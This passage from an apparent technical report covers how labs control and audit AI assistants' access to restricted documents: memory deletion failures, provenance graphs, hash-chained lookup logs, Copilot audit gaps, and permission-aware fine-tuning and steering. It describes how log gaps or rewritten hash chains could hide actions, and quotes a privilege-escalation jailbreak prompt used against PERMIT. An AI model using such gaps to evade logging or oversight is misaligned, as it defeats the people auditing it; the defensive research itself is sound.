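The remaining disclosures have several possible causes. The language model had probably learned many of the facts from Wikipedia during its original training, so it could answer without the page. Permitted pages may also state the same fact, or the model can infer it from several of them. In one example, the search returned only permitted pages, but the model still gave a person's birthplace after access to that fact had been revoked.

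If an assistant can still state an unpublished result after the report of it is deleted, the most likely source is another internal document. A general model from outside the lab cannot have learned the result in training. For example, if a lab deletes the report of a failed run but the minutes of a meeting mention the failure, the assistant can answer from the minutes. An administrator should therefore search for the fact as well as the file before declaring the deletion complete. If the lab has fine-tuned the model on its own documents, the answer could also come from the weights.

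Tavakoli and Sanderson call their figures illustrative because they tested one simple public system, and other search engines or models could give different results. Other labs can reuse their method more easily than their figures, but they need a long list of questions because rare disclosures are easy to miss. If 0.5% of questions lead to a disclosure, the chance that 100 questions reveal none is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. With 1,000 questions, it is less than 1%.

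### Copies that the assistant has made

Once an assistant has retrieved a document, its content can spread to places that the index does not list:

- An open session still holds the retrieved text, possibly for days if an agent has a long task.
- An agent's memory stores facts and notes from earlier sessions and adds them to later ones.
- Summaries and reports may combine the document with many others.
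- Code can contain a secret setting or method without any mention of where it came from.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) adds cached outputs and stored instructions for carrying out a task, which can remain visible after someone removes their source.

Asking an assistant to forget a fact does not reliably work. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three commercial products. ChatGPT brought up a fact again after the user had asked it to forget. In Copilot, the user also removed the fact from saved memories, but Copilot could still find it in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but its replies to those messages still indirectly contained the information.

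Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems with 135 requests to forget information. To pass, a system had to remove the information, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts later, and withstand attempts to extract the deleted fact. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. Some left the information recoverable by simple attacks, while others deleted far more than the user had asked. One reason for these failures is that some systems store the same fact several times, in the original conversation, as an extracted fact and in a compressed note.

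A delete function can even create a new copy. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, a widely used open-source memory program, writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history file. In a short test, they deleted every memory that matched two secret messages. Afterward, no active memory mentioned the secrets, but all three secrets were still in the files.

Stored memories can also undo the effects of unlearning in the model itself. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), researchers applied three unlearning methods to two models, then gave the six resulting versions access to stored memories. In five of the six, the memories improved answers about the material that unlearning was meant to remove.

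In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an artificial code, let the memory software write a summary, and deleted the original record. One direct question then recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. Control agents that had never received the code produced it in none of 400 cases. A secret can also be recovered from its parts. In another test, the memory contained only the separate parts of a code and a public rule for combining them, and three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never produced the whole code, but they often revealed the other parts.

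### Following a document through its copies

A system can delete derived copies if it keeps provenance records, which list the material that went into each output. Ohrimenko stores these records as a graph. Each message is a point, and an arrow leads from every message in the model's input to the model's reply.

In one example, a user writes in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the assistant confirms this in message 2. Messages 4 and 8 never state where the user lives, but a reader could work it out from them. A search for "Paris" would find only the first two messages. The graph has arrows from message 1 to messages 2, 4 and 8, because message 1 was part of the input for all three. To delete the fact, the software follows the arrows and removes all four messages but keeps the rest of the conversation.

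The search for copies must also follow indirect connections. If message 1 influenced message 4, and message 4 influenced message 8, a fact in message 1 can reach message 8 even when message 1 is no longer in the model's input. So limiting an agent to its most recent messages does not remove information that came from older ones.

Ohrimenko compared this method with deleting every message whose embedding was similar enough to the request. In the larger of two tests with invented personal profiles, the assistant answered 2.5% of questions about facts deleted through the graph, close to the 1% for a model without memory. With similarity-based deletion at a moderately strict setting, tested on 20 of the profiles, the assistant still answered 9% of questions about deleted facts, and its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. At the setting that matched the graph method's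 rate of deletion, that accuracy fell to 25.8%.

In a research lab, an agent might read ten documents and write a summary, which another agent might use to write training code. If the lab withdraws one of the ten, the graph leads to both the summary and the code. The software can discard the summary and write a new one from the other nine, as Ohrimenko suggests. The code is harder to replace because other programs may depend on it, so an engineer would have to inspect it and perhaps rewrite it. Version-control systems record who changed a file and when, but not normally which documents an agent had in its input, so the lab would have to store that list with each change.

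The graph covers only what passes through the system. If a researcher reads the summary and types its main finding into a new document, no arrow connects the two. Saleh and colleagues recovered no codes after the software had removed or rebuilt every summary that depended on the deleted record, but they had designed the test so that every dependency was recorded. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the reliability of such deletion across memory systems as an open question.

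Ameur and colleagues combine provenance with cryptographic erasure, so the software does not have to find the copies. Each original item has its own key. When the model writes a new memory, the software calculates that memory's key from the keys of everything in the model's input. If a summary comes from documents A and B, its key depends on both. Destroying A's key makes the summary's key impossible to calculate, so the summary and anything written from it also become unreadable. This includes copies in backups, because the software encrypts each memory from the start.

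To test the system, the researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had a model write memories from the conversations, and deleted the original messages. They then simulated an attacker with every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the secrets. With a separate key for each item, or one key per period (epoch key rotation), the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into memories whose keys still existed. With linked keys, the attacker recovered none.

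The price is that deletion also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the secret. The software can't tell which parts of its input the model actually used, so it counts all of them. If a memory draws on *f* original messages, and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the probability that the memory survives is

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of messages are deleted, a memory that draws on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that draws on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, so each memory depended on about 180 messages on average. Deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of the memories. When the model instead wrote its notes from four messages at a time, the same deletion destroyed 3.8%.

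Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving material restored answer quality. For the whole-session summaries, a score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after the rewriting, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. The notes from four messages scored higher even before any deletion, at 31.8. The researchers also tried linking each memory only to the three inputs most similar to it. This destroyed far fewer memories, but the attacker could still learn the subject of 13 of the 71 secrets.

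Research agents often read long documents and many notes at once, so under the strict rule one withdrawal could delete much of their memory. A lab that expects withdrawals could have its agents write separate notes on each document or project and combine them only when a question requires it. The experiments used small models and short personal secrets, so the exact losses would differ for research agents.

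Linked keys cannot protect a fact that an unrelated document repeats, or one that somebody copied out of the system before the deletion. If the lab has since trained a model on the agents' transcripts, the keys have no effect on its weights. The provenance graph also remains readable after a deletion. An intruder can see from it that a deleted item existed and how many memories came from it, but not what it contained. An investigator can use it to find which notes and reports once depended on a withdrawn document.

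## What a record of lookups can prove

A provenance graph connects a document to the notes and reports that agents wrote from it. An investigator also needs an access log to find out which people received the document. With retrieval, every request goes through the search service, which can record which documents it released and to whom. A model's weights can't provide a comparable log because they hold no separate record for each document.

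### What an entry should contain

NIST's catalogue of security controls requires an audit record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. For a lookup, this means recording the person, the agent, the time, the query, the documents and versions returned, the permission rule and the answer.

The sample entry below continues Lena's case. She had left the project's group but could still find a result that a colleague filed afterward, because the search relied on a group list from midnight.

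| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 88214 |
| Time | 12 March, 14:05:31 |
| Person | Lena, signed in with her own account |
| Agent | Research assistant, session 5521 |
| Query | "Which learning-rate schedules failed on the large model?" |
| Documents returned | Document 412, version 7, pieces 3 and 4 |
| Permission rule | Member of "project readers", group list copied at 00:00 |
| Answer delivered | Answer 9034, encrypted copy kept |
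| Hash of the previous entry | 9f3c…e1 (shortened) |

The entry shows that Lena received the new result, because version 6 of the document did not yet contain it. It also shows that the service released the text because the group list was 14 hours old. The fault was therefore in the update schedule, and Lena did not need to get around the check.

When an agent works on a long task, the query field records queries that the agent wrote and the person may never have seen. The entry should therefore link to the person's instruction, or an investigator may blame an employee for a query that the agent wrote.

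The log also can't include documents that a pre-filter excluded, because the service never compared them with the question. If someone without clearance keeps asking about a secret project, only the wording of their queries will reveal it.

Fifty agents that each make 120 lookups an hour produce 144,000 log entries a day. Nobody can read that many, so the log needs separate fields that software can search, for example to list everyone who received version 7 of document 412.

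### How a hash chain exposes changes

Someone who wants to hide a lookup may try to edit the log, and system administrators can often do so. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and with a good function nobody can in practice find another text that gives the same value. Each log entry stores the previous entry's hash, which the software includes when it calculates the new entry's own hash.

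A toy version shows the arithmetic. Suppose the hash is the last two digits of 7 × the previous hash + the document number. (A real hash function, such as SHA-256, would cover every field of the entry.)

| Entry | Document | Stored previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 00 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 12 |
| 2 | 518 | 12 | 7 × 12 + 518 = 602 | 02 |
| 3 | 233 | 02 | 7 × 2 + 233 = 247 | 47 |

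To hide the release of document 412, an administrator changes the number in entry 1 to 430. The hash of entry 1 becomes 30, but entry 2 still stores 12, so anyone who checks the chain will notice the mismatch.

The administrator can also recalculate all the hashes that follow. Entry 2 then gets the hash 28 and entry 3 gets 29, and the chain is consistent again. But if an auditor outside the administrator's control wrote down the last hash, 47, the evening before, the auditor can detect the change because the last hash is now 29. For this protection to work, the lab must regularly send the latest hash to someone else. If it does this once a day, an administrator can still rewrite up to a day's entries without detection.

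The outside copy also protects the end of the log. Without it, the administrator could delete entry 3, and the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

A hash chain cannot reveal that the software failed to write an entry. If the assistant releases a document without logging it, the next entry links to the last one in the log and every check succeeds. The chain also preserves any false entry the software writes, such as one with the wrong person's name.

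### Missing entries in Microsoft's Copilot products

In practice, a record of lookups can be incomplete. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally records that Copilot opened the file for the employee. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that this record was missing if the employee asked Copilot not to link to the file. The heise article *AI assistant* reports that such a request produced only an empty log entry.

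According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman found the weakness by accident when he was trying to produce log entries to test a product and noticed that some were missing. Ordinary users could therefore have caused the same gap without meaning to. He does not report opening files that he had no right to read. The danger came from people with legitimate access, such as an employee who collects documents before leaving for a competitor.

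The log entry depended on the link, which suggests that Copilot logged the files it cited in the answer and not the files it read. If so, the fix is to write the entry when the search service releases the text, before the model can influence what happens next.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Korman published the finding that month. He writes that Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. He also writes that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier. Customers cannot recover the missing entries, so for the period before the fix, the lack of an entry is poor evidence that an employee did not read a file through Copilot.

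A related failure continued into 2026. It concerned Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and affected changes to an agent's settings rather than single lookups. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, describes how the security company Datadog made a series of changes to a test agent, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's documentation. Four kinds of action had left no entry:

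- changing how the agent checks its users' identity
- changing the settings that control the recording of conversations
- sharing the agent with other employees
- publishing a new version

Together, these gaps would have let someone with editing rights remove an agent's sign-in requirement, turn off the recording of its conversations and publish the changed agent. That person could then have questioned it anonymously from outside the company. Copilot's own interaction log would not have recorded those questions, because it covers only signed-in users.

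Datadog confirmed in October 2025 that the log was recording all four actions. In November two of them, the changes to sign-in and to conversation recording, were missing again. They were still appearing only some of the time when Knowles published the account in March 2026. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Knowles does not report that anyone exploited the gaps, but an intruder would have had the most reason to hide these two changes.

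Both discoveries came from performing a known action and then looking for its entry. A lab can automate this with a script that requests harmless test documents every hour. It can also compare two independent counts. If the search service handled 10,000 requests in a day and the assistant's log contains 9,940, then 60 entries are missing, although the comparison does not show whose they are.

### The OpenAI recorder case

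A criminal case from October 2026 shows how investigators can use a record of questions to an internal AI tool. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. OpenAI staff found it two days later.

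No court has ruled on these allegations. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that Alfozan did not enter a plea at his first hearing, and his lawyer has said the accusations seem wholly out of character. Alfozan later left custody on a $1 million bond. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

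Part of the case concerns questions Alfozan allegedly asked an internal "productivity" tool. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), citing the prosecutors' summary and the BBC's reporting on the complaint, reports that the questions dated from 17 August to 16 September and concerned building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where leaders and outside partners met. AsiaOne reports that a court filing also alleges he used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

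Published accounts differ on the wording of one question. Bot Mutiny quotes the BBC's version as "how about external partners, where would they usually meet with OpenAI at". *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) has "where would those usually meet with". The difference doesn't change the meaning, but a log should keep the exact text so that a court doesn't have to rely on a paraphrase.

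A single question about a room or a calendar is ordinary, since employees need to know where to meet. Such questions become more significant in sequence and alongside other evidence. The last of the dated questions came 12 days before the alleged installation. Gioino reports that cameras also placed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, although he had no authority to use the room. A log showing only that he had used the tool would have added little to the camera footage.

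The public record does not show whether the questions raised an alarm at the time. *Fortune* asked OpenAI whether it had known of them before staff found the device, but had received no answer when it published Gioino's article. OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the device's origin and identify the employee, but it has not said which records those models examined.

A log can show which account was used, but investigators must infer who was typing from other evidence, which can be hard. In the same case, prosecutors also cite questions to a chatbot about how to build and conceal a recorder. The questions came from an account associated with Alfozan's wife, whom the complaint does not charge. Investigators connect the account to him through identifiers and internet addresses that it shared with his own.

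In November prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan had photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). A lookup log might show that an employee opened a file, but it would not show that the employee photographed the screen. OpenAI had said in October that it had no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not contradict the later allegation, because it does not cover other confidential documents.

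### Tracing leaked text to the people with access

In the recorder case, investigators looked for the actions of a known suspect, but after a leak to the press they have only the published text from which to identify one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by the news site The Information, OpenAI's security team uses a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. When an article about internal matters appears, the team gives the tool its text. The tool then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

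The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The Decoder suggests that the company's in-house data agent, which also searches Slack messages and documents, could be used for this.

Suppose an article contains three unpublished facts. The tool finds a document for each, and 300 employees could open the first, 80 the second and 40 the third. Only 15 could open all three. If the lab also has a good lookup log, the log may show that six of those 15 received all three documents in the month before the article appeared.

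Those six are people to interview first. The journalist may have had two sources who each knew part of the story, so neither needs to be among the 15. Someone may have heard the facts in a meeting or read a summary that the tool did not find. An innocent employee who works on all three subjects would also appear among the six.

The method works best when few people can open each document. If all three documents sit in a common repository that 2,000 employees can open, checking who had access rules out almost nobody. The investigator also needs the permissions as they stood before the leak, so the lab has to record every grant and withdrawal of access as well as the current access control list.

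### Access that the log misses

A log entry shows that the service delivered a passage to an account. The employee may have skimmed the passage or closed the window without reading it. If a former employee later uses a similar method at another company, the entry shows that they could have learned it from the document, but the new employer may have discovered the method independently.

Engineers can test afterwards whether a passage affected an AI agent's answer, although no such test exists for a person's memory. They ask the same model the same question several times with the passage in its input and several times without it, then compare the answers. To make this possible, the lab has to keep the full input and the exact version of the model.

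If an assistant searches through one shared service account, every entry carries the same name, and an investigator must match the times against a separate record of conversations to identify the user. If 30 people used the assistant in the same minute, the match may be impossible. Delegated identity solves this by recording both the person and the agent in each entry, but it cannot detect an intruder who uses a stolen account. When Hacktron's researchers took over an OpenAI employee's account, any entries for their actions would probably have carried that employee's name.

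People can also read documents without going through the search service. An engineer who copies a code repository to a laptop may create one log entry for the copy and none for the thousands of files read there later. Someone with access to the database files can read the index directly and may recover deleted embeddings. File stores and code repositories usually have their own logs, which a lab needs to combine with the assistant's log. This works only if all the systems use the same identifier for each person and their clocks agree.

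Derived copies create a less obvious gap. If Lena asks for a summary that an agent wrote from document 412, the log entry lists the summary and not the document, so an investigator who searches for "412" will miss her. The investigator must first use the provenance graph to find every note or report that depends on the document, then search the log for each one.

### Secrets and staff in the log

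A detailed log is a valuable target. The query "Why did removing the warm-up phase ruin the large run?" reveals a failed experiment even if the log omits the answer. If the log also contains the answers, it holds copies of secrets from every project, and people who run or analyse it may see secrets they don't need for their work. Deleting a document from the index doesn't remove its content from the logged answers.

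Keeping only a hash of each answer reduces the risk. An investigator can later hash a suspicious text and check whether it matches, but cannot read the original answer from the log. Even a slight change in wording breaks the match. Short answers need more protection. If the answer is a single learning rate, an intruder could hash a few thousand likely values and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it prevents this.

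A lab that wants to keep the full text can encrypt it with a separate key for each project and give the keys to someone other than the log's administrators. An investigator would then need that person's consent to read an answer. If the software calculates the hash chain from the encrypted text, the lab can later destroy a key without invalidating the chain. The names, times and document numbers can stay readable.

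The log also lets a lab monitor its staff. An employee's questions over a year can reveal doubts about a project, plans to change teams or a health problem unrelated to security. A tool that also covers Slack and email, as OpenAI's reportedly does, reveals much more. Employees who expect scrutiny may avoid sensitive questions, or put them to a private chatbot, which takes the secret outside the company and leaves no entry in its log. A lab can limit the intrusion by setting a date for deleting old entries, requiring a stated reason for each search of the log, and recording those searches too. But deleting entries early can destroy evidence, because investigators often learn of a leak only months later.

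### Access records in US trade-secret law

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Access records can help the owner show that it put its written restrictions into practice and that a particular employee obtained the secret.

A federal appeals court considered a paper version of the same arrangement in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991). Rockwell made printing presses and kept its engineering drawings in a vault. Only authorised employees could enter, and they had to sign each drawing out. However, they were free to make copies, and many drawings remained with outside manufacturers. The trial judge thought these precautions too weak and ruled against Rockwell without a trial. The appeals court reversed. It held that whether precautions are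 reasonable depends on what further ones would cost and how much they would help, and that a judge can rarely settle this without a trial.

The decision predates the 2016 statute that lets companies bring such claims under federal law, but its reasoning suggests that a lab does not need a perfect log. A log can also hurt the lab's case if it shows that hundreds of people outside a project regularly retrieved the project's documents and the lab did nothing. A defendant can cite those entries to argue that the lab's measures were not reasonable.

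## Setting access for a model trained on restricted documents

A model's weights hold no separate record for each document, so a lab cannot check permissions document by document. It can either control who may use the model at all or try to make the model answer each person according to their permissions. The first option is secure but often blocks more access than necessary. The second is more flexible, but experiments so far do not show that it would stop a determined employee from getting restricted information.

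### What training leaves in the weights

Suppose a lab trains a model on a report containing the sentence "Run 17 diverged after we doubled the learning rate at step 40,000." The model may later reproduce the sentence word for word (verbatim memorisation). It may instead retain the fact without the wording, and answer that doubling the learning rate late in a large run is risky. If the lab trains it on several hundred such reports, it may also get better at diagnosing failed runs in general, a skill that no single report supplied.

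Software that compares answers with the original text catches only verbatim copying. Bhatt and colleagues stress that paraphrase can reveal a secret just as well. For example, a model trained on a company's pay policies may explain them to an employee outside the personnel department without quoting a line. General skill gained from restricted reports is harder to classify, because a person without clearance could benefit from every report without receiving a recognisable fact from any of them.

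Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated how much a model can store. They trained models on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a billion weights could therefore hold about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Ten thousand research reports of 30,000 characters each take up about 300 megabytes as plain text, so in principle they would fit.

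This figure is an upper limit and does not predict how much of a particular report a model will memorise. A model that a lab fine-tunes has already used much of its capacity on its original training data. Morris and colleagues also found that when they trained a model on more ordinary text than it could store, it memorised less of each text and generalised more. But Bhatt and colleagues cite studies in which memorisation increased with the size of both the training data and the model. A lab cannot tell from such averages whether its most valuable recipe is among the memorised texts.

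### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose a rule that does not depend on how much the model has memorised. If a lab fine-tunes a public model on a set of restricted documents, a person may use the resulting model only if they are allowed to read every document in the set. The permitted users are the intersection of the documents' access control lists (ACLs).

The rule works because even a perfect extraction attack would only give users documents they can already open. This assumes that the starting model is public. If the lab starts from an internal model already trained on restricted documents, the intersection must also include the ACLs of those documents.

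Suppose document 1 is open to Ana, Ben and Chen, document 2 to Ana and Ben, and document 3 to Ana and Chen. The lab can train a model on any combination of them:

| Training documents | Who may use the model | Documents × people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Chen | 3 |
| 2 | Ana, Ben | 2 |
| 3 | Ana, Chen | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | Ana, Ben | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | Ana, Chen | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | Ana | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Ana | 3 |

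Training on all three documents leaves Ana as the only user, while training on the first two leaves Ana and Ben.

Suppose the lab has trained a model on documents 1 and 2, and Ben loses access to document 2. The lab can quickly block Ben from the model, but he then also loses its help with document 1, which he may still read. Or the lab can retrain the model on document 1 alone. Ben and Chen may use that version, but it no longer helps Ana with document 2. To serve all of them fully, the lab has to keep the old model for Ana and run the new one alongside it.

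Granting access is easier than withdrawing it. If Chen gains access to document 2, he is then cleared for both training documents and can immediately use the existing model.

The number of permitted users can fall quickly as the training set grows. If each document were open to a random 99% of staff, only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) could read all 100 documents in a set. Real permissions overlap more, because documents in the same project usually share an access list, but a single stray file with a short list can still exclude almost everyone.

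Bhatt and colleagues considered softer protections and rejected them as a basis for access control. A lab can remove names and repeated passages before training, but a training recipe contains no names, and its overall structure may be the secret. Filters on the model's answers check for patterns such as account numbers, but they cannot detect whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read.

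Differential privacy adds random noise during training to guarantee mathematically that no single document changes the result much. For any outcome, the probability with the document in the training set is at most *e*^ε times the probability without it. A smaller ε gives better protection but requires more noise. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns very little about any one document.

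However, a research project usually fills many documents that repeat the same facts. For a group of *k* documents, the bound becomes *e*^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1, the bound for 50 reports on one project is *e*⁵, or about 148, which gives almost no protection. Lowering it to 1.11 for the whole group would require ε = 0.002, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that the noise needed to protect large groups would make the model useless.

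### Choosing documents and users together

A company with thousands of documents needs a systematic way to choose which ones to train on. Bhatt and colleagues draw the permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, users (people or groups) on the other, and a line wherever a user is on a document's ACL. A safe model corresponds to a biclique, which is a set of documents and a set of users in which every document has a line to every user. Each row of the table above is a biclique.

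The choice is a trade-off between what Bhatt and colleagues call entity coverage (how many people or groups can use the model) and document coverage (how much of the material it learns). A model trained only on documents open to the whole company can serve everyone, but it learns little that is specific to any project. A separate model for each employee could use everything that employee may read, but it would cost far too much.

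If an administrator already knows who should use the model, the task is simple. The software goes through the documents once and keeps those that all the intended users may read. Otherwise, it can look for the biclique with the most lines, which is the one with the largest product of documents and users. Finding it is an NP-complete problem, and exact methods become very slow when the graph is large and dense, as company permissions often are. The paper therefore uses a shortcut:

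1. Take each distinct ACL in the collection as a starting point.
2. Find all documents that everyone on that list may read.
3. Add any other users who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard the combination if it has too few documents or too few users.
5. Of the combinations that remain, choose the one with the largest product.

In the example with Ana, Ben and Chen, the list for document 1 gives a product of 3, and the other two lists give 4 each. The software can therefore choose either documents 1 and 2 for Ana and Ben or documents 1 and 3 for Ana and Chen.

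The shortcut finds the best combination whenever that combination's users exactly match an existing ACL. This is likely but not certain in a large company, where a few groups control access to most documents. Suppose Ana shares one document with Ben, a second with Chen and a third with Dana. Each of the three ACLs gives one document and two users, so the score is 1 × 2 = 2. A model trained on all three documents for Ana alone would score 3, but the shortcut misses it because no document has Ana as its only reader.

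The product is also a crude measure of value. A model trained on 300 documents for 200 people scores 60,000, while one trained on 1,000 documents for 40 people scores 40,000. The first ranks higher even if the work depends on results in the 700 missing documents. The method also counts a group as one user, so a group of 200 employees weighs no more than a single person. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important users and documents more weight, but leave this to future work.

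### Copilot Tuning after a permission change

Microsoft says on its *FineACL* project page that it has deployed the solution in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a customer's own documents. In the original version, as Microsoft describes it, an employee selected the documents and the groups that should have access to the model. The software left out every file that those groups could not read. It also suggested other groups, so that the model could safely learn from more of the material. Preparing the documents and training the model could each take up to 24 hours.

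The product applied the rule only during training. In January 2026, Microsoft warned in its overview that later changes to the training documents' permissions did not automatically carry over to the model, so administrators had to update the model's permissions themselves. Microsoft also recommended in its FAQ treating each model as a copy of its training data, because deleting or changing the original data does not change the model.

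Whether Ben can still use the model therefore depends on how he loses access. If he had the model through a group and an administrator removes him from that group, he loses the model too. But if the owner of document 2 removes Ben's group from the document's ACL, the model's own access list stays the same. Ben can then keep using the model until an administrator notices the mismatch and corrects it, with no fixed limit on how long that takes. A search index would usually pick up the change within hours or days through a scheduled update.

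To close this gap, a lab needs a list of the documents each model was trained on. Software could then recalculate the intersection whenever a document's ACL changes and block anyone who is no longer in it. For a model trained on a thousand documents, the software would have to monitor a thousand ACLs.

According to the administrators' guide that Microsoft had online in May 2026, the software takes a snapshot of the selected documents for training and records their permissions at that moment. Later edits to the originals do not change the snapshot, and the rules on how long the originals may be kept do not apply to it. The snapshot lasts as long as the customer keeps the tuned agent (the assistant built on the model), up to two years. A lab that withdraws a document must therefore deal with the readable copy in the snapshot as well as the weights.

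An administrator can block a tuned agent immediately, or delete it together with its model and snapshot. Switching off the tuning feature is a less reliable way to end access. According to one passage of the guide, this also stops people from using existing tuned agents, but according to others, people can still use those agents.

By June, Microsoft had rewritten the overview to state that tuned agents honour the ACLs of their training data and return only information the user may access. It had also removed the warning about later permission changes. The product may now follow such changes, but the guide from May still described permissions recorded at the time of tuning, so an administrator would have to test this by removing a person's access to one training document and checking whether that person can still use the model.

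Microsoft then announced that it would pause tuning by 20 August 2026 and move the feature to Copilot Studio. It planned a public preview from September and a general release from December. Agents with tuned models keep working in the meantime, but customers without access to the new version cannot retrain a model during the pause. If Ben loses access to document 2, such a customer can only block or delete the whole model.

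### How many models separate projects require

The all-documents rule becomes expensive when people work on different combinations of projects. Suppose a lab has *n* projects and wants to give each employee a model trained on all the projects they are cleared for, and no others. Each project is either in an employee's clearance or not, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^*n* possible clearances. One of them is empty, and the public model covers it. That leaves up to

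2^*n* − 1

fine-tuned models. With three projects there are seven, like the seven rows of the table above. With ten projects there are 1,023, and with 20 there are more than a million.

A lab needs this many models only if somebody holds every possible combination of clearances. Ana, Ben and Chen have three different combinations, so they need three models, and a lab with 500 employees needs at most 500 for individual use. But 500 models would be expensive to train and run, and transferring an employee to a new project can create a combination that no existing model fits. Conversations between several people can require additional models. For example, if Ben and Chen share an assistant, it needs a model trained on document 1 alone.

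In the full set, each project is part of 2^(*n* − 1) models, or 512 when there are ten projects. If the lab withdraws a whole project, it can delete those 512 models without retraining any, because the other 511 already cover every combination of the remaining projects. If it withdraws only one document from a project, it has to retrain all 512. Training a separate adapter for each project instead would take ten training runs, if the adapters work well together.

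### One model that adapts to the user's permissions

Some researchers have tried to avoid separate models by making a single model adapt its answers to the user's access. The direct way is permission-conditioned training, in which each example contains a description of the user's permissions, a question and the answer that user should get. For example, the question "Why did run 17 fail?" appears once with a project member's permissions and a full explanation, and once with an outsider's permissions and a refusal. *SudoLM* (2025), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, instead trains the model to release restricted knowledge only when its input contains a secret key.

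Two papers from 2026, with several authors in common, describe methods that change a model's activations without changing its weights. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer calculates from the input and passes to the next layer. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question with different descriptions of the user's permissions and compared the activations. Different permissions produced clearly separate clusters, and most of the difference lay in a few directions. In a Qwen model whose activations have 3,584 numbers, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation, although it took 162 to reach 95%.

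PERMIT changes the activations mainly along such directions. If *h* is the list of activations and *R* is a matrix that picks out the permission-related directions, the method first calculates *z* = *Rh*. It then computes a corrected version, *z*′ = *W*ₖ*z* + *b*ₖ, where *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ are small sets of numbers trained for permission level *k*. Finally it replaces *h* with

*h* + α*R*ᵀ(*z*′ − *z*)

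where α sets the strength. In a toy case with activations (3, 1, 2), suppose that only the first number concerns permissions, that the correction for Ben's level halves it, and that α is 0.5. Then *z* is 3, *z*′ is 1.5, and the first activation becomes 3 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 3) = 2.25. The other two stay the same, which is meant to protect the model's other abilities. A second version, called gated, multiplies each permission-related number by a factor between 0 and 1.

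Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on about 16,000 documents from a simulated hospital administration with four roles, each with four permission levels. Leakage is the share of test answers that disclosed anything above the user's level. F1 measures usefulness from 0 to 100 and is high only if the answer's facts are correct and few permitted facts are missing.

| Control | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Llama | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B | F1, Qwen |
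|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 85.3 | 97.0% | 77.3 |
| Permission rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 83.2 | 42.2% | 53.8 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 61.6 | 17.7% | 61.7 |
| PERMIT, gated version | 0.1% | 81.9 | 11.0% | 71.1 |
| PERMIT, version with *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ | 0.0% | 82.8 | 2.5% | 80.4 |

The researchers also attacked the Llama model with requests such as "Pretend you have administrator privileges". Under these attacks, leakage was 14.0% with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with the better version of PERMIT.

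These are good results for such a light method, but in the tests PERMIT only had to keep the model from repeating restricted text in its input. A lab that uses retrieval can solve that problem more simply by not supplying the text. A lab cannot withhold knowledge that is already in a model's weights, so steering would be most useful there, but the experiments did not test that case.

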